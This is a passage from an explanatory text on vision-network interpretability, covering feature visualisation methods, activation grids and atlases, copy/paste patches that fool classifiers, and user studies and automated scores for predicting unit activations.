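Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe on three networks, using pictures of 500 classes. MACO's pictures were closer to real images of the class, as measured in the networks' inner layers. Other classifiers recognised them more often. DenseNet correctly classified 84% of the pictures MACO made for one transformer, compared with 32% for the 2017 recipe. These measures apply only to class outputs, so they don't show how well MACO works for hidden units.

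In the same study, removing MACO's random crops and added noise raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the pictures less like real images. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that some informative pictures, including those of spurious features, may need a spectrum unlike that of natural images. MACO can't produce such pictures.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the statistics of real images instead of maximising activation. For a hidden unit, it collects the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. It then adjusts a new image until the channels in several earlier layers have the same distribution of activations for that image as for the patches.

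Suppose one channel has activations of 2, 9, 8 and 7 at four positions of the new image, while the real patches' activations, sorted from highest to lowest, average 6, 1, 0 and 0. VITAL pairs the values by rank, so the 9 gets a target of 6, the 8 a target of 1, and the 7 and 2 targets of 0. The update reduces the squared differences between the activations and their targets. This discourages the repeated snouts and eyes that fill many older pictures, because a real patch rarely has high activations everywhere.

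Matching alone would also reproduce irrelevant background in the patches, such as grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score from an attribution method, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit being studied. To separate a polysemantic unit's meanings, it groups the top patches by similarity and makes an image for each group. For one channel in ResNet-50, this produced separate images of burritos and dog bodies.

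CLIP, a model that matches images to text, chose the right class for 67% of the pictures VITAL synthesised for ResNet-50's classes, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. For 90 hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues also estimated how often a synthesised image activated the neuron more than one of its 50 top photographs did. VITAL scored 0.56, MACO 0.26 and the 2017 approach 0.31. The last two scores are surprisingly low for methods that maximise activation, though the crops and noise that both methods used may have reduced them. Participants in a user study also preferred VITAL.

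VITAL's pictures depend heavily on the real images it copies. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 67% to 47%. For hidden units, this dependence removes part of the reason to synthesise images. If the top patches for unit 3 are all cats, VITAL will produce an image of a cat, no matter how strongly the unit responds to cars.

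*A Distributional View* derives its prior from an explicit principle. Among all distributions of images whose average activation is at least some chosen level, it selects the one closest to the distribution of natural images. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of a natural image, *s*(*x*) is the activation, and *β* grows with the chosen level. Each image keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with activation.

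Suppose 8% of natural images show cat faces, 2% show car fronts and the rest show neither. Unit 3 has an activation of 4 for cats and cars and 0 for everything else. With *β* = 1, the formula multiplies the shares of cats and cars by *e*⁴, or about 55. Rescaled to total 100%, the distribution is 69% cats, 17% cars and 14% other images. Cats are still four times as common as cars, and a grid of four samples would contain no cars nearly half the time, so a larger grid is needed to show rare meanings reliably.

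The paper introduces EnergyDPS to draw samples from this distribution. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation for that prediction, and moves the noisy image in that direction. This only approximates the formula because the exact correction is too hard to compute.

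The researchers compared methods on 100 random features in DINOv3 at similar activation levels. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO. The advantage almost vanished in a later layer (0.4283 against 0.4274). Four people also rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made it. All four gave EnergyDPS a higher average, but three favoured it by less than half a point on the four-point scale and the fourth by more than two and a half, so the size of the overall advantage depends mostly on one person.

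The paper also tested the influence of the prior by replacing the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, which lowered the QualiCLIP score to 0.48. In another test, it varied the activation level of a single feature. At high levels the pictures showed tennis balls, and at low levels they showed green courts with white lines, which a method that only maximises activation would have missed.

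EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per picture on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 4,252 to search ImageNet for a feature's top examples. But one pass through the dataset can rank images for every unit in a layer, so the search may well be faster than EnergyDPS for more than about 45 units.

In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to arrange image codes into two clusters, one for high activation and one for low, so they don't need to run a new optimisation for each image. They move a photograph's code towards one of the clusters and pass the result to a diffusion model, which generates a version that should activate the target more or less strongly. They tested this mainly on brain regions, using predicted activity. Compared with an earlier method, it produced more realistic images and larger decreases in activity for all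 seven regions, but larger increases for only three.

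## Map a whole layer with activation grids and atlases

The pictures discussed so far each show one unit or one direction, but units rarely activate alone. Activation grids and atlases visualise whole activation vectors, so they show the combinations of units that real inputs activate. A grid covers a single photograph, while an atlas summarises up to a million on one map.

### One photograph, position by position

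*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* begins with the activation vector at one position in one photograph. It pairs each unit's activation with a picture synthesised for that unit, then sorts the pairs from strongest to weakest to form a "semantic dictionary". For the dog on the lawn in the toy layer, with the activation vector (3, 5, 0), the dictionary would show a picture of grass beside the 5, then a snout beside the 3. The article uses pictures rather than written labels because words lose detail and some visual patterns have no good name, such as the glittering strip of sunlight on rippling water.

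At mixed4c, a dictionary for a single position can have hundreds of entries. An activation grid replaces them with one picture, synthesised for the whole activation vector at that position. It does this for all 196 positions and arranges the pictures in the same 14 by 14 grid, so a viewer can see roughly what the layer detected in each part of the photograph.

These pictures don't show how strongly the layer responded. The vectors (3, 5, 0) and (0.3, 0.5, 0) point in the same direction and would get the same picture, although the first is ten times as long. In the article, each cell's area is therefore proportional to the length of its vector, so the first cell would be ten times as large as the second.

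Separate searches for neighbouring positions may also produce pictures that don't match, such as one dog snout facing left and the next facing right, as *Activation Grids*, a code notebook that accompanies the article, explains. The notebook therefore builds each picture from two parts, one unique to that position and one shared with positions that have similar activations. Every picture can still become any image, but the search finds matching ones more easily. The resulting grid is much easier to look at, but some of its consistency comes from the method, so a grid in which every snout faces left is not evidence that the layer detects which way snouts face.

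### From hundreds of channels to a few groups

The shared parts in that notebook come from non-negative matrix factorisation, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also uses to simplify a layer. The method arranges the activations for one photograph as a table *A*, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to *A*:

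*A* ≈ *WH*

Each row of *H* is a group of channels that tend to respond together, and each row of *W* gives the amount of every group at one position. No entry in either table can be negative.

Suppose three positions have the activation vectors (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Two groups describe them exactly. The first group is (1, 2, 0), with amounts of 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions. The second is (0, 0, 1), with amounts of 0, 0 and 3. A viewer now has two pictures instead of three, each with a map of where its group appears. The saving is much larger in a real layer. Six groups reduce mixed4c's 100,352 activations for a photograph to 4,248 numbers, although the groups and amounts then only approximate the original activations.

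Excluding negative numbers makes the approximation less efficient because groups can't cancel each other out, but the article reports that the resulting groups seem more independent and meaningful. The same method can factorise attribution scores instead of activations, which gives groups that describe what contributed to the answer.

The groups explain only the photograph that produced them. Each new photograph needs its own factorisation, and its first group may be unrelated to the first group from any other photograph. Grids have the same limitation, since each covers one photograph and nobody can compare thousands of them by eye.

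### Building an atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a way to combine a million photographs. Andrej Karpathy had made a similar map in 2014 by arranging photographs so that those with similar activations were close together. An atlas shows synthesised pictures instead of the photographs, which makes it clearer what the network responds to in them. The procedure has five steps:

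1. Run a million random ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. At mixed4c, this gives a million vectors of 512 numbers.
2. Use UMAP or t-SNE to give every vector a position on a flat map. These algorithms try to keep vectors that are close together in the layer close together on the map.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
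4. Synthesise a picture for each average. The program can also draw cells larger where more vectors fall.
5. Label each cell with the class it supports most, using the average attribution of its vectors.

The fourth step needs a suitable objective. If *v* is the average vector for a cell and *h* is the activation vector of the image under construction, the usual choice is to maximise the dot product *h*·*v*. But this can reward an image for activating many things strongly, including things that are not in *v*. The atlas instead maximises

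(*h*·*v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|*h*| |*v*|)ⁿ

which is the dot product multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose *v* = (1, 0) and *n* = 2. An image with *h* = (3, 3) has a dot product of 3, and its angle of 45 degrees gives a squared cosine of 0.5, so it scores 1.5. An image with *h* = (2, 0) has a dot product of only 2, but it points in exactly the right direction and scores 2. The plain dot product would have preferred the first image, half of whose activation has nothing to do with the target.

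The researchers also "whiten" the activations, rescaling the space so that the directions in which activations vary most don't dominate. They found that whitening can improve the pictures but did not fully understand why.

### Reading the map

The top left of the mixed4c atlas shows animal heads, or more exactly a mixture of eyes, fur and noses that could belong to many mammals. Below them are fur and backs, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and water. The other side shows many variations of text, with people above them. Fruit and other round foods are arranged mostly by colour.

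Each label gives the class that a cell supports, which may not be what its picture shows. Some pictures of water are labelled "starfish" or "hippopotamus", although no animal is visible. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so pictures of people have labels for things they use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". In early layers the labels are fairly arbitrary, since a texture alone is weak evidence for any class.

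Atlases of successive layers show how the network's categories develop. Mixed4a has a vague mammal-like region. By mixed4b, animals and people have separated, and later layers divide the map into narrower regions. Sand and water are separate at mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar", but by mixed5b a single picture combines them.

An atlas can also show what two classes share. In mixed4d, the parts of the atlas that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network needs something else to distinguish the two, and the water is an obvious candidate. This reading is plausible, but the article didn't test it by removing the water from photographs, and it says it picked these examples for brevity.

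### Choices that change the atlas

The researchers generally used a million vectors but found that 100,000 were often enough. A smaller sample may miss small or rare features. For example, if the program skips only the outermost ring of positions in mixed4c, 144 remain. A feature that occupies two of them in every photograph of one class will then appear in about 14 of 1,000 samples from that class, but in only one or two of 100. An atlas also depends on its dataset, as top examples do. The researchers sampled from the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned.

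Cell size works like the width of the bars in a histogram. Large cells can hide a rare feature by averaging it with more common ones, and small cells produce too many pictures to look through. Some of the article's interactive atlases use smaller cells as the viewer zooms in, instead of one fixed size.

UMAP and t-SNE can give different maps of the same vectors, and so can different settings of either one. The article describes both methods as reasonable. It used UMAP for whole layers and generally got better results from t-SNE for single classes, perhaps because those have fewer vectors. A conclusion is safer if it rests on a region that appears with both methods and several settings.

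The last choice is whether to map the whole layer or a single class. A class atlas keeps only the vectors that matter to the class, which can be selected in two ways. Filtering by rank keeps a vector only if it supports the chosen class more than any other. Filtering by magnitude keeps a vector if its support for the class is large, even if it supports another class more. Suppose one vector adds 4 to the "great white shark" score and 5 to "baseball", while another adds 1 to "great white shark" and less to everything else. For a "great white shark" atlas, the rank filter keeps only the second, and a magnitude filter with a threshold of 3 keeps only the first. The rank filter is good for finding weak background features that are specific to a class, but it hides shared features that support another class more.

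### The baseball and the great white shark

The best-known result from an atlas depended on that choice. The class atlas for "great white shark" at mixed5b contains water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something that looks like a baseball. That part of the atlas is labelled "baseball", and its next strongest classes are other kinds of ball, so a rank filter would probably have removed it.

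The same picture of a baseball appears on the shark's side of an atlas that compares "great white shark" with "grey whale". This kind of atlas places each vector horizontally by how much more it supports one class than the other, and uses t-SNE to group similar vectors vertically. The researchers suggested that the network was using one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark.

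If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make the network more likely to classify the image as a shark. When the researchers pasted one in, the network's top prediction changed from "grey whale" to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the top prediction became "baseball".

Other pairs of classes showed similar cases. The atlas comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" had a round, shiny metal object on the diver's side that strongly supported "steam locomotive", and the network seemed to be using it to recognise air tanks. In the comparison of "frying pan" with "wok", noodles supported "wok". This is a different kind of fault, because noodles look nothing like a wok. They probably appear with woks more often than with frying pans in the training photographs, which makes them a spurious cue.

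The researchers also tested sets of ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 40% of images, or about 50% when the researchers chose the most effective corner and size for each image. OpenAI, whose staff worked on the atlases with Google's, reports that the noodles succeeded 45% of the time and that some other patches reached 93%. Since the overall rate was 40% to 50%, some patches must have done much worse.

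This is better evidence than the Summit graph that linked tench to hands, because the researchers changed the input and measured the effect on the network's answer. A patch could work just by covering part of the whale, so they compared each patch with one of random noise. Noise is a fairly weak control, though, since any recognisable object might disturb the network more than noise does. The test also doesn't show that the stitching is responsible. Comparing baseballs with and without stitching would have separated its effect from that of a round white object.

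The researchers also note that some pairs of classes don't reveal a patch like this, and some pictures in an atlas don't work as one. They tested only one network, and patches optimised to fool a network work far more reliably. They expected a more systematic search to find more patches than a person looking at an atlas would. They claim only that the atlas revealed this weakness before they knew to look for it.

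Later work supports both the result and the prediction. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) built a program that synthesises patches to cause a chosen mistake, then searches 265,457 ordinary images for ones that produce similar activations. They tested it on a ResNet18 with all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of, three of which came from the atlas article. The program found working patches for all nine, and most showed features similar to the originals. Such weaknesses therefore also exist outside InceptionV1 and can be found without an atlas.

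Casper and colleagues also found that these mistakes depend heavily on the classes involved. For pairs that the network already tended to confuse, 6.9% of 50,000 ordinary patches succeeded at least half the time, compared with only one patch in 1,000 for pairs of unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic. The atlas researchers had also compared related classes, so their success rates probably wouldn't carry over to arbitrary pairs.

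### Averages that no input produces

An average can describe none of the things that went into it. Suppose one half of a cell's vectors are (4, 0), from dog snouts, and the other half are (0, 4), from car wheels. Their average is (2, 2), even if no photograph ever activates both units together. The atlas will still synthesise a picture for it, and the objective makes matters worse:

| Image | *h* | Dot product with (2, 2) | Score with *n* = 2 |
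|---|---|---|---|
| Snout only | (4, 0) | 8 | 4 |
| Wheel only | (0, 4) | 8 | 4 |
| Snout and wheel combined | (2, 2) | 8 | 8 |

The plain dot product gives the three images equal scores. Weighting angle more heavily removed irrelevant content in the earlier example, but here it favours a hybrid of snout and wheel, which a viewer could easily mistake for a concept the network has learned.

One warning sign that a cell mixes different meanings is an average shorter than the vectors that went into it. The vectors in this cell each have a length of 4, but their average has a length of 2.8. If they all pointed in the same direction, the average length would also be 4. Real photographs help too, because a cell whose crops divide into snouts and wheels clearly has no single meaning.

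*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) builds a "feature attribution atlas", which maps only the images relevant to one chosen feature. The atlas averages attribution vectors instead of activation vectors, so the averaging problem remains. As another check, the paper passes each synthesised picture back through the network and colours its border by how strongly the picture activates the feature. This shows whether a picture has the effect its place on the map suggests, but not whether real inputs ever look like it.

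### Distances and paths

The distance between two far-apart regions of an atlas is a poor measure of how different their activations are, because a flat map can't preserve all the distances in a layer. In 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat map only three can. If a layer has four equally different groups, a map that puts them at the corners of a square makes the diagonal pairs look 1.4 times as far apart as the others. With hundreds of groups, much larger distortions are unavoidable. UMAP and t-SNE prioritise keeping close neighbours together, which makes long distances on the map less reliable.

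Paths across the map are similarly uncertain. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* traces one path along which the number of fruits seems to increase, and another that leads from a single person to a crowd. It notes that the researchers drew these paths on the finished map and don't know what the paths look like in the layer's original activation space, where a curve that is smooth on the map could jump back and forth.

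The researchers tried grouping the vectors before flattening them, using k-means and other clustering methods, but judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret. Clusters also don't provide a map that people can zoom into. The judgement about the pictures was subjective, and clearer pictures aren't necessarily more accurate.

*TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) applies this alternative to 300,000 vectors from InceptionV1. It groups the vectors by length into 70 overlapping ranges, then clusters those in each range using distances in the original space. It draws a dot for each cluster and connects two dots if their clusters share any vectors. The result is a network of branches and loops instead of a continuous map.

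At layer mixed4c, Rathore and colleagues found a cluster with two branches, one apparently for animal legs and the other for human faces. UMAP and t-SNE had scattered the vectors in these branches across the whole map. To check that the branches were real, the researchers took about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region and projected them onto a plane with principal component analysis, a simpler method that keeps the directions of greatest variation. The vectors in the branches stood out from their neighbours. They had not stood out in the same projection of all 300,000 vectors, so an overall map can hide real structure.

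The method's results depend on several settings that nobody has a reliable way to choose, and Rathore and colleagues warn that users may keep adjusting them until they see what they want to see. The method also still averages each cluster to make a picture. One cluster at mixed4d contained foxes, Siamese cats and hogs, and its picture mixed colours and textures without matching any particular body part.

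### Missing combinations

An atlas shows combinations of features but not the individual features that make them up. Suppose a layer has 20 directions for objects and 20 for backgrounds. A large sample could contain up to 400 combinations, each with its own place on the map, and the map would not show that they come from only 40 directions. A combination missing from the sample, such as a dog underwater, would not appear, even though the network might handle it well. The atlas article acknowledges this loss and suggests that matrix factorisation might recover some of the structure, but it had no working method. One later approach is to map the individual features found by a sparse autoencoder.

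Hohman and colleagues object that atlases also ignore the connections between layers, rely on random samples and take a lot of computation. Computing an atlas takes from several minutes to several hours, which is reasonable for studying a trained network but inconvenient for checking a network repeatedly during training.

### Comparing layers and models

Each atlas has its own arbitrary layout, so dogs may be at the top left in one layer's atlas and at the bottom right in the next, with nothing linking the two regions. The researchers considered this a serious obstacle to using atlases to improve networks, because it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models.

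Simple networks are an exception, because their classes can serve as landmarks. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) made atlases for two networks that recognise handwritten digits. One had 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and the other had 2,048, but both were 99.0% accurate. Both atlases clustered vectors for the same digit, but only the wide network's also separated different ways of writing a digit, such as 7s with and without a crossbar. Pictures of the wide network's single neurons looked less like digits than the narrow network's did, so they would have made its features seem worse.

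Gilboa and Gur-Ari then tested whether the extra detail was useful. They trained networks of different widths on one task, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a new task. Wider networks did much better on the new task, despite similar accuracy on the original one. Part of this gap may exist because very narrow layers discard information, as Gilboa and Gur-Ari acknowledge. Even so, the experiment supported a difference that the atlases had suggested and accuracy on the original task had not revealed.

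For larger networks, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, developed ConceptEvo, a shared map of units instead of activation vectors. The method first places the units of one trained network so that those with the same top images are close together. It then positions each image so that the average position of a unit's top images is close to the unit. Any unit from another network, or from an earlier stage of training, can then be placed at the average position of its own top images.

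Park and colleagues tested the map by showing 260 people sets of six units, five from the same group and one chosen at random, and asking which belonged together. Agreement between people and the map was 0.90 for units from the original network and 0.86 for units from different networks and stages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The map also revealed a training failure. When the researchers trained a network called VGG16 with steps that were too large, almost all the units in its last convolutional layer came to respond mainly to backgrounds.

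*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses an outside model, CLIP, as the common reference. For each unit, the method crops the top images to the relevant part, converts the crops into vectors with CLIP, and averages about 30 of them. CLIP places text in the same space, so a user can type a phrase and find the closest units. To compare two networks, the method matches each unit in the first with the most similar unit in the second, then averages the similarities.

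Both shared maps solve the alignment problem, but they are further removed from the network's own activations. A unit's position depends only on its top images and, in SemanticLens, on which images CLIP embeds close together. Averaging is also a problem here, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars is placed between the two groups, possibly beside units that detect neither. Dreyer and colleagues compute a separate score for polysemantic units, which can help users spot such positions.

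The original kind of atlas is also still used. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) builds atlases for transformers that analyse tissue images. For each grid cell, it starts with a random image and adjusts it until the transformer's activations match that cell's target.

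## Test whether people can predict a unit from its pictures

Clear pictures can still give someone the wrong idea of a unit, as clear patterns in top-activating sentences did with BERT. A stricter test is to show someone pictures for a unit, then two new images, and ask which new image activates the unit more. The network's activations show which answer is correct, and someone who guesses will be right half the time.

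Prediction is stronger evidence than a feeling of understanding because a failed prediction can show that an idea is wrong. Someone who thinks unit 143 of mixed4a detects dogs' heads may be satisfied with that label, but they will probably choose wrongly when asked which activates the unit more, a hairless dog or the spoon that looked like dog fur.

### Photographs beat synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe. To make the task as easy as possible, the researchers took one new photograph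 from the 20 lowest of 50,000 for that channel and the other from around 100th from the top.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks answered questions about 45 channels. They were right close to 50% of the time with no reference images, 82% with synthetic images, and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. With photographs they were also more confident and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster.

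The second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images (the abstract gives 65%) and 73% for photographs. With all 18 images, it was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. The first experiment used the same layout with different channels and participants, and its accuracy for synthetic images was 82%. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the comparison online with 260 people in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), and got 65% for synthetic images and 84% for photographs. The advantage of photographs therefore seems reliable, but the original 82% probably overstates how well people do with synthetic images.

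Ten of the 23 participants in the second experiment were experts, and they did no better than the others. Participants did only slightly better on channels that the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence that hand-picking channels doesn't matter, because only nine were hand-picked.

Participants also rated how intuitive the synthetic images seemed as explanations of photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged close to zero, but the same people later did much better than chance. The ratings alone would therefore have underestimated how useful the images were.

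One objection is that reference photographs have an unfair advantage when the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but people can also choose correctly by matching irrelevant features. If a snout detector's top photographs all show dogs on lawns, someone who wrongly thinks it detects grass will still correctly choose a new photograph of a dog on a lawn over one of a kitchen.

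### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their main experiment to catch this kind of mistake. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering 16% of the image. They placed one square to minimise the channel's activation and the other to maximise it. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who thinks a snout detector responds to grass should get the answer wrong, because covering the grass does not change the detector's activation.

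The experiment used 18 channels of InceptionV1 and five groups of 50 online participants. The group that saw no reference images scored 60%. The group that saw synthetic images scored 67% (the abstract gives 68%). The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and scored 66% or 67%. All four groups that saw reference images scored significantly higher than the group that saw none, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

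Even the improvement over no pictures is small. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. People who saw pictures of what activates the unit scored about four points higher than these simple rules, which ignore the unit. Participants' carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the two lead researchers took the test and did only one to six points better.

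This result is disappointing for synthesis, whose main advantage is supposed to be separating what activates a unit from what merely appears beside it. If people could use that advantage, synthetic images should have beaten photographs. The test was fairly crude, though, because when a square is large enough to hide a dog's whole face, we can't tell whether someone knows that the unit responds only to the eye. Results also varied a lot between channels, and people tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

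### The case for showing both

One reply is that synthetic images are meant to accompany real examples, not replace them. Researchers commonly look at both, and comparing them led to some of the better discoveries, including the spoon and the diagonal composition in Stable Diffusion.

The mixed condition in the occlusion experiment tested this idea. Participants who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than those who saw nine photographs. This is only moderate evidence against the reply. The mixed group saw four fewer photographs, so the result doesn't show whether adding synthetic images to a full set would help. The margins of error were also three to five points, which could easily hide a small benefit. The task with two different photographs would be a better test because its scores depend more on the pictures, and Borowski and colleagues suggested trying the combination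 on it.

Both tasks also measure how well people apply a set of pictures within a few seconds. A researcher may spend an hour on one unit, and may get an idea worth testing from a single odd picture. These experiments provide little evidence about how useful the pictures are for that kind of work.

### Larger networks and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether bigger networks or more training data make units easier to understand. A bigger network might help because it has more room to give each feature its own unit. The researchers compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on one million to 400 million images. They tested 84 random units per network and collected answers from 30 people per unit.

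With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network. They did not do clearly better on any network than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs. They also scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images on every network where the researchers compared the two.

These scores describe only the extremes of each unit's behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, using less extreme new photographs but the same reference images. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with reference photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. With reference photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. A photograph at the 99th percentile still ranks high, at roughly 12,800th of the 1.28 million or so in ImageNet's training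 set. Someone who has learned a unit from its top nine images may therefore be unable to recognise most of the images that activate it strongly, let alone those that activate it moderately. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes weren't reliably easy to predict with less extreme photographs.

The harder version would be unfair if the top images and the slightly weaker ones activated the unit for different reasons. The researchers looked for a separate cluster of very high activations and found only a smooth tail. This makes different reasons less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a polysemantic unit that responds slightly more to cats than to cars could also have a smooth tail.

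In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a different problem when they replaced the nine top photographs with nine from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, the chance level, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, presumably because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the nine least activating ones.

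It is useful to know what a unit ignores, but this test was supposed to measure something else, and the size of the effect differs between networks. The 2023 study scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Measured against their real baselines, ResNet-50 was 23 points above and ViT-B/32 about 26, which reverses their order, so small differences between networks on this task shouldn't be given much weight.

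### A program in place of the participants

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed having a computer answer instead of people. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed another automated test, the Machine Interpretability Score, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks.

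The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. Let *E*⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and *E*⁻ the weakly activating ones. For each new photograph *q*, the program computes its average similarity to each set, *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) and *s*(*q*, *E*⁻), and takes the difference:

Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻)

If *q*⁺ is the photograph that really activates the unit more and *q*⁻ is the other, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

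*p* = *σ*(*α*[Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)])

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *α* is a constant that controls how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of photographs.

Suppose *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, while *q*⁻ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the number in the square brackets is 0.4. If *α* is 6, then *p* is about 0.92. If both photographs resembled the two sets equally, *p* would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

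The researchers fitted *α* to 5% of the units in the 2023 human data. For individual units, the program's scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 for such noisy human data. For whole networks the correlation was 0.98. The researchers then picked the 42 untested units that the program rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each of two networks, and tested these units on 236 people. People did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest. This is good evidence that the program can replace people on this task.

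DreamSim has no information about the unit beyond the reference images, and checks which photograph looks more like them. If that predicts human accuracy almost perfectly, people may be doing the task in much the same way, without forming a precise idea of what the unit detects. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The average score peaked after the first of 100 passes through the training data, then declined while the network became more accurate. A high score means that the unit's top images look alike, but the unit may still detect something trivial.

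GoogLeNet had the highest average score of all 835 networks, which supports the old impression that its units are unusually easy to interpret. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Studies using other measures found different relationships. Dreyer and colleagues measured the clarity and polysemanticity of top examples, checked these measures against user studies, and found that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks were less interpretable. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between interpretability and accuracy in six transformers. Whether more accurate networks are harder to interpret seems to depend on which networks and which measure a study uses.

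The program found no systematic difference between a layer's original units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. This is surprising because people did better with directions than with units in the ResNet-50 experiments. However, the analysis was exploratory, and a measure of overall visual similarity might miss the kind of precision that an autoencoder adds.

### Pointing, describing and rating

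Colin and colleagues also developed two alternatives to choosing between two images. They used sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine top photographs, and heat maps of where the feature responded in them. In one task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis included about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

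A click scores 50 if the response at that spot equals the photograph's average, and 100 if the click lands on the strongest spot. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as computed by a language model.

| Network | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
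| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but these features had the lowest agreement and the lowest click score, meaning that people were worst at predicting where they would respond. People did well with the synthetic images for InceptionV1, although they found them only moderately intuitive. These results give little reason to trust how convincing a picture feels.

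The best predictor of a network's click score was how closely its features' responses were confined to small, well-defined areas. The researchers treat 50 as the chance level, but random clicking can score lower. For example, if a feature responds in one small area, the average response may be higher than the response in 80% of the photograph, and random clicks would then score about 35 on average. The scoring therefore works against features confined to small areas, yet networks with such features still did best. However, only six networks were tested. The heat maps also come from an attribution method that may be wrong, though rescoring the clicks with a second method gave broadly the same ranking.

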